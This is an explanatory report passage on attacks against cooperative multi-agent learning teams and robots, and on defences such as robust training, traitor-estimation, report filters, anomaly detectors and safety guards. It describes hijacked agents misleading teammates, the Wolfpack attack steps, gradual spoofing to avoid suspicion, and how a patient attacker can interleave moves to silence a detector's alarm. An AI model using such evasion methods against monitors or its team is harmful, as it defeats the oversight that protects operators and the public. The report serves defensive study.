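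The researchers had contacted Unitree in May, and say the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. The researchers had also tried to warn the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2, but got no answer.

The Go1, an older Unitree robot that pushed boxes and played football in the cooperative MARL experiments, had a different problem, a hidden access route. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that a US congressman called the route intentional. Unitree replied that its newer models, including the Go2 and its humanoids, had a more secure design and were unaffected. That may have been true of this route, but the September disclosure concerned those same newer models. Makris said he could not tell whether such flaws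 were deliberate or careless.

The best evidence for robot-to-robot spread came a year later. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes how another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, found new flaws in the G1 and used one compromised robot to attack a second. He tested this on only two robots in one room. Unitree responded much better this time, fixing a weakness in its cloud service within about two months and paying him $5,000. The flaws in the robot's own software will take longer to fix.

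Researchers demonstrated these attacks, and the accounts don't mention anyone using the flaws against a working fleet. But the researchers had complete access. Laflamme says an attacker could replace the robot's onboard AI models, alter how it perceives and moves, and switch off collision detection on a machine that weighs about 40 kg. This is more access than an attacker needs to turn the robot into a compromised agent. An attacker could also falsify what the robot senses and what it tells its teammates.

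An attack that spread from robot to robot could also remove the need to mislead the others. In the laboratory attack on ten gathering robots, the attacker controlled one and had to influence the other nine through that robot's movements. If each hijacked robot could take over one more every ten minutes, the attacker would control all ten within 40 minutes.

### How does real access compare with the research?

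The entries below describe these cases in the terms used for attacks on learned teams. They are inferences about what the attackers' access would allow, since none of the attacked systems is known to be a learned team.

| Case | What the attacker could control | Observation attack | Message attack | Compromised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong light show | Satellite reception, if the interference was deliberate | Only by blocking a reading | No | No |
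| Drones diverted by spoofing | Measured position | Yes, for position only | Only if the drone passes its false position on | No |
| False commands to Russian drones | Commands from the operator | No | Yes, on the operator's link | No, the drones only fell |
| Polish wind and solar farms | Monitoring and control equipment | Probably | Probably | Possibly |
| Smaller Polish heat and power plant | The plant's controllers | Probably | Probably | Yes, at least to stop the machinery |
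| Unitree robots | The whole robot | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These cases make some assumptions in the attack papers look less far-fetched. The Misalign attack, which makes agents' observations inconsistent with each other, worked well only when it reached at least half of the team. The attackers in Poland reached at least 30 separate sites in a day, which makes that requirement look less demanding. White-box attacks also look more practical, since someone who can replace the models on a robot can presumably copy them too.

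The usual limit on the size of a disturbance fits less well. In the papers, no reading may differ from the truth by more than $\epsilon$. A spoofed drone can end up in another country. Attackers do have to avoid suspicion, but an analyst whom Vakulina quotes explains that they do so by leading the drone off course gradually. The limit is therefore on how fast the error grows. If $e_t$ is the position error after $t$ steps,

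$$|e_{t+1}-e_t| \le \epsilon \quad\text{so}\quad |e_t| \le t\,\epsilon$$

when the error starts at zero. At one metre per second, it could reach 3.6 km after an hour. A policy that withstands small, fixed errors in simulation has not faced this kind of test.

The real attacks differ most from the research in what the attackers tried to do. In the research, a hijacked member of the team keeps working and misleads the others. In Poland, the attackers spent weeks inside some of the networks and then broke the equipment. The jammers and spoofers wanted to bring drones down or turn them away. This supports the objection that anyone with enough access for a subtle attack can use a blunt one instead. A blunt attack may not be easier to recognise as an attack, since the staff at the second Polish plant watched their turbine stop and still thought a contractor had done it.

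## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Robust training, in which a team practises against a simulated attacker, has the best test results. In simulated battles, it raised the win rate under a coordinated attack from 39% to 93% without reducing normal performance. Filters for false reports and detectors for hijacked machines also work in tests, but they can discard true reports and wrongly flag machines that haven't been hijacked. Fixed safety guards are already in public use on Interstate 24, where a learned team controls the speed-limit signs. These guards limit each machine's actions, but not always the team's combined behaviour.

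### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training looks for the policy that earns the most reward when every sensor, message and teammate works. Robust training puts an attacker in the simulator and looks for the policy that earns the most under the worst attack. This is the max-min objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu}\ J(\pi,\nu)$$

Here $\pi$ is the team's joint policy, $\nu$ is the attacker's policy, and $J$ is again the team's expected discounted reward. In practice, the trainer alternates between improving the attacker against the current team and improving the team against the current attacker.

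This objective can make a team too cautious. Suppose policy A scores 20 in normal conditions and 9 under the worst attack, while policy B scores 18 and 16. Max-min training selects B. If a fraction $q$ of missions come under attack, A averages $20-11q$ and B averages $18-2q$, so B has the higher average only if $q$ is above 2/9, about 22%. An operator might still choose B when attacks are rarer, because a score of 9 could mean a dropped load, and an attacker can wait for the mission that matters most.

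The result also depends on which attacks the simulator includes. A team trained only against false sensor readings may have no defence against a hijacked teammate.

### Attacking the agents that come to help

Many robust training methods attack one agent at a time, so the others learn to cover for it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed an attack that exploits this response:

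1. The attacker picks one agent at random and replaces its action with the one that the team's value estimate rates worst.
2. The attacker calculates how much each teammate's preferences would have to change to make up for the loss. The teammates with the largest changes are the likely helpers.
3. For the next three steps, the attacker replaces the helpers' actions with the worst ones too.

A separate network predicts how the battle will develop, so the attacker can strike when these four steps would do the most damage. On most maps, the attacker could strike only once or twice per battle.

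The matching defence, WALL, trains a team against this attack. The table gives average win rates over six SMAC battles, with five training runs for each. All the teams used QMIX.

| How the team trained | No attack | Random attacks | Attacks on one agent at a time | Wolfpack attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Against random attacks | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
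| Against attacks on one agent at a time (ROMANCE) | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Against the Wolfpack attack (WALL) | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

ROMANCE did well against the kind of attack it was trained on, but slightly worse against the Wolfpack attack than a team trained only on random disturbances. WALL did best against all three attacks. In a battle that Lee and colleagues replayed, the other units moved to protect those under attack, and the team won.

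WALL did not measurably reduce performance in normal play, but some defences do. RARL, an older method, won only 92.5% of its games without an attack. Robust training also takes longer. Each team here trained for three million steps, starting from a policy that had already trained for one million. An attack can also be too strong to learn from. In a battle with eight units on each side, training worked best when the attacker targeted three helpers and deteriorated when it targeted four.

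WALL still lost about one game in six on that map under attack. The Wolfpack attacker also releases its victims after a few steps, whereas a hijacked robot can misbehave for a whole mission. Lee and colleagues tested QMIX and two related algorithms but not MAPPO, the usual choice for physical teams.

### Working out which teammate to distrust

A team that treats every member as a possible traitor can't cooperate well, and one that trusts every member is easy to betray. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, train agents to estimate who is compromised and act on that estimate. In a Bayesian game, players don't know each other's type and update their beliefs from what they observe. Here the two types are honest and compromised, and the objective becomes

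$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat{\pi}} V_{\theta}\Big]$$

where $\theta$ lists each agent's type, $p(\theta\mid H)$ is its probability given an agent's history $H$, $\hat{\pi}$ is the compromised agent's policy, and $V_\theta$ is the expected reward to come. The agents still prepare for the worst that a traitor could do, but they weight each possible traitor by the evidence.

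Suppose a robot starts by assuming a 1% chance that a teammate is compromised. At each step, an honest teammate has a 5% chance of driving away from the meeting point, while a compromised one always does. After one such move, Bayes' rule raises the robot's estimate to only 17%, but a second consecutive move raises it to 80% and a third to 99%.

The agents can't do this calculation exactly because they don't know how a compromised agent would behave, so a neural network estimates the probabilities. It learns to do this in the simulator, where the trainer knows which agent is compromised. After training, each agent can use the network with only its own history as input.

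In the SMAC test, four units fought three, so if an attacker controlled one of the four, the other three were an even match for the enemy. Under attack, the Bayesian team scored close to the maximum reward, about the same as a team that was told which unit was compromised. Without an attack, it did about as well as ordinary MAPPO. In a team trained with a competing method, two damaged units retreated when the compromised unit advanced, apparently responding as if it were coming to relieve them, and a third unit was left to die.

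The training also helped against false observations, which the agents had never encountered in training. Li and colleagues explain that a false observation does harm through the action it causes, so teammates can respond to that action as they would to any other bad one.

This method assumes one compromised agent per episode and has been tested only in games. Its theoretical advantage over less adaptive robust policies is guaranteed only as time goes to infinity, when the agents have enough evidence to identify the compromised one. A hijacked drone that behaves perfectly until the final approach would give the other drones very little evidence.

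### A voltage controller that practises on false readings

The best power-grid result comes from Chung and Zhang's *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026). They trained one central agent, not a team, to set 20 solar inverters and other devices once an hour on a simulated 123-bus network. The white-box attacker could falsify every voltage reading by up to 0.1 per unit, so a true 1.00 could appear as anything from 0.90 to 1.10.

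The study tested two attacks. A one-step attack changes the readings once, in the direction that most favours a bad decision. A repeated attack takes 20 smaller steps and recalculates the direction each time. The agent trained on true data for the first 1,000 of 9,000 episodes. After that, attacks occurred with a probability of 50%.

| How the controller trained | Reward, no attack | Reward, repeated attack | Voltage violations, repeated attack |
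|---|---|---|---|
| On true data only | −7.11 | −19.96 | 5,437 |
| Against the one-step attack | −6.88 | −10.35 | 257 |
| Against the repeated attack | −6.73 | −8.49 | 0 |

Rewards closer to zero are better. Violations are totalled over 50 simulated days, with one counted for each hour that a bus is more than 5% from its intended voltage.

Robust training slightly improved performance under normal conditions. Chung and Zhang suggest that the attacks made the agent explore more situations. However, the ordinary controller was a weak baseline, with 650 violations even without an attack. Robust training might have reduced the normal performance of a better controller.

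The controller avoided every violation despite such unreliable voltage readings, likely in part because the attacker left its other inputs alone, including the battery levels and the previous device settings, so it could learn to rely on those. If so, an attacker who also falsified those inputs might succeed. The test used the same maximum error as the training, so it doesn't show what happens with larger errors.

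### Filtering what teammates report

A filter is meant to stop false reports before a policy acts on them. Suppose five drones measure the same distance and report 10.0, 10.2, 9.9, 10.1 and 50 metres. The mean is 18.04 metres, which is far from every reading. The median, the middle value when the readings are in order, is 10.1 metres, and it would still be 10.1 if the false report were 50,000.

The median works as long as fewer than half the reports are false. If two drones report 50 and the others report 9.9, 10.0 and 10.2, the median is 10.2, which is a genuine reading. If a third drone also reports 50, the median becomes 50.

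Attackers who control two drones in a swarm of five may not need to hijack a third. In some swarms, drones adjust their reports to match their neighbours', which normally helps to correct sensor errors. In a conformity attack, the two hijacked drones exploit this to make an honest drone copy their false reports, so three of the five reports are false.

*Securing Cooperative Sensing in UAV Swarms Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with 500 drones that send yes-or-no reports, such as whether a target is present. The drones imitate their neighbours according to a fixed rule rather than a learned policy. In the model, attackers who reverse their reports more than half the time eventually mislead most of the honest drones, however few attackers there are. Imitation alone would eventually make honest reports no better than a coin toss, so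 even a small, consistent bias can mislead the majority.

Suppose a third of the swarm is malicious and reverses 80% of its reports, and honest sensors are wrong 10% of the time. Under the model's equations, about 320 of the 500 reports end up wrong. A majority vote then gives the wrong answer almost every time. Reputation systems also fail, because they rate drones as trustworthy for agreeing with past decisions that were wrong.

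The new filter predicts how many honest drones the attackers have misled so far. If it predicts that 64% of reports will be wrong, it treats a large majority for "no target" as evidence that there is one. In these conditions, it was right at least 99.95% of the time, while majority voting and the reputation systems were right less than 0.4% of the time. When attackers reversed only 30% of their reports, all the methods were right more than 99% of the time, and with the fewest attackers the new filter did slightly worse than the reputation systems.

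The filter needs estimates of how many attackers there are and how often they lie. Ren and colleagues found that it stayed above 99% when both estimates were off by 20%. But they assumed that attackers don't change their behaviour, which an attacker could exploit. The same equations suggest that if the malicious drones began reporting honestly, about 73% of all reports would eventually be correct. A filter still set to treat most reports as wrong would then reverse the right answer.

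A simpler defence is to collect each drone's own reading before the drones exchange information. In the example above, only about 157 of the 500 reports would then be wrong, so a majority vote would give the right answer. The simulation supports this, since every method gave the right answer at the start, before the false reports had spread. This defence isn't possible if the drones must agree among themselves without a ground station.

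Filters can also do harm when everyone is honest. If four robots report a clear corridor and the fifth detects a person behind a corner, a majority vote discards the only useful report. Such filters suit teams whose members measure the same thing, but can be dangerous when each member senses something different.

### Detecting a hijacked robot

A detector looks for members that don't behave like the rest of the team. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel, 2025) tests one on wheeled robots that spread out to monitor an area. Each robot moves to the best place to monitor the points closest to it. A hijacked robot can hide a spot by occupying it, because the others move away to cover the rest of the area and no other robot watches that spot.

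The researchers trained a neural network on 37,249 moves by honest simulated robots. Given a robot's surroundings and its teammates' positions, the network estimates how likely an honest robot would be to make each move. The detector averages the logarithms of these likelihoods over all the robot's moves and raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold. It needs no examples of attacks, which is useful because nobody can list every possible attack in advance.

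The test included robots that drove straight to their target, robots that edged towards it after a period of normal behaviour, and robots that broadcast false positions on the way. In simulation, the detector caught at least 80% of each type and wrongly accused fewer than 5% of honest robots. In 206 runs with three to five physical robots, detection was slightly worse. False positions were harder to catch there because the arena was small, so a robot's reported position jumped less when it revealed its true one.

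This is good evidence that a detector trained in simulation can work on real machines. But the robots followed a fixed rule, and each test run had exactly one hijacked robot. Wenger and colleagues hope to extend the method to more complex learned behaviour.

False alarms would be the main drawback in everyday use. If a team has ten uncompromised robots and each has an independent 5% chance of triggering a false alarm per mission, about 40% of missions would have at least one. Suppose an attacker hijacks one robot once every 1,000 missions. The operator would get about 500 false alarms for each real attack, and the detector might still miss the attack. A stricter threshold that lowers the false alarm rate to 1% would reduce the 500 to about 100, but the detector would catch fewer attackers.

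If an alarm depends on the average score of a robot's moves, a patient attacker can also hide suspicious moves among normal ones. Suppose a normal move scores 5, a suspicious one scores −10, and the alarm sounds when the average is below 3. After three normal moves and one suspicious move, the average is 1.25 and the alarm sounds. Four more normal moves raise the average to 3.125, and the alarm stops. Wenger and colleagues saw this pattern in one of their examples. Keeping the alarm on until somebody checks the robot would prevent this, but it would also prolong every false alarm.

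Once the detector identifies a hijacked robot, the other robots can ignore its position. In one demonstration, an honest robot then moved into the area the attacker had tried to keep for itself. Ignoring a robot is easy when it is only watching an area, but much harder when it is holding one end of a load.

### What safety guards can and can't limit

A safety guard checks each action against fixed limits and replaces a forbidden one, often with the nearest permitted action. It doesn't need to detect an attack to do this. A guard can cap a robot's speed, keep a drone out of a restricted area or stop an arm from pushing too hard. If the guard works and its own sensors are correct, these limits hold whatever the neural network does.

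Actions that are each permitted can still add up to a forbidden result. Suppose 100 home batteries share a transformer that can supply 300 kilowatts, and each battery may charge at up to 5 kilowatts. At full power they draw 500 kilowatts together, even though each stays within the limit its guard enforces. The same problem arose with the three inverters that together pushed a line's voltage out of range.

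In Chung and Zhang's simulation, the controller could choose only settings that each device allowed, yet the attack on the ordinary version still caused 5,437 voltage violations. In SMAC, a hijacked unit can also make its team lose using only legal moves.

One solution is to divide the shared limit in advance. If each battery may draw only 3 kilowatts, all 100 together can never exceed 300, and they don't need to exchange messages. But on a night when only 40 batteries need charging, they draw 120 kilowatts when they could safely have drawn 200, so charging takes two thirds longer than necessary.

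The other solution is a guard that limits the total. It wastes less capacity, but it relies on reports of what every battery is doing, and these can be false. Measuring the current at the transformer would remove the need for those reports. In general, a guard is more trustworthy if it measures the harm directly and doesn't share its sensors with the policy.

Guards also have to limit how fast settings change, because otherwise a hijacked inverter could still carry out the back-and-forth voltage attack within its permitted range. The drawback is that inverters respond more slowly to a passing cloud.

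When a guard or detector finds a serious problem, the system can switch to fallback control, a simpler mode that doesn't depend on the learned policy. Inverters can return to droop control, robots can stop, and drones can hover and then land. These modes perform somewhat worse but behave more predictably.

The fallback must also be safe when the whole team uses it at once. A hundred drones descending to the same landing site may collide, and many solar plants disconnecting together can destabilise a grid. An attacker may trigger the fallback, as the Ukrainian unit did when it used its jammer to turn Russian drones back. A detector with many false alarms would also trigger it, without any attack.

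### How to test a team before using it

Guo and colleagues propose testing a team in three ways, because an attacker needs only one weakness:

- **Disturbed states:** The tester falsifies what the agents sense while the policy is running.
- **Disturbed actions:** The tester takes control of one agent and trains it to make the team fail.
- **Disturbed rewards:** The tester corrupts the rewards during training. This tests the training process rather than the finished policy.

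QMIX and MAPPO teams did badly in all three tests. MAPPO did better against false observations but lost every game in the action test, where QMIX won two of its 64 games.

The action test also helps to answer an objection to earlier attack studies, that a team with a traitor may lose only because it is one member short. In one battle, a learned team of ten honest units and one traitor faced 11 enemies. In the standard version of this battle, ten trained units beat 11 enemies almost every time, so being one unit short probably doesn't explain the defeat by itself. The comparison is imperfect because the ten honest units had trained as part of a team of 11.

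Testing a defence only against a weak attack can make an unsafe controller look safe. The voltage controller trained against the one-step attack had no violations when it faced that attack again, but 257 under the stronger, repeated attack.

Testers also need to measure the harm itself, because the attack that lowers the reward most may not cause the most harm. On the ordinary voltage controller, the one-step attack lowered the reward more than the repeated attack did but caused fewer violations (3,000 compared with 5,437).

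It also takes many trials to show that a defence is reliable. Guo and colleagues ran 32 games per test. A team that won all 32 could still have a true failure rate of almost 9%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 games without a loss, and the result would apply only to that attack and that version of the policy. Simulators make that many trials practical, but researchers still need a smaller number of tests on physical machines to check that the simulator is realistic.

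### What does EU law require?

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 sets duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. A team of trained agents that set speed limits or controlled grid voltage could count as high-risk if its failure would endanger people or property.

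Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with other systems. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article doesn't set a minimum score or prescribe any of the defences described here.

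These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has delayed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for AI in critical infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore doesn't require a combat drone swarm to pass a robustness test, although it could apply if an operator also used the swarm for civilian work.
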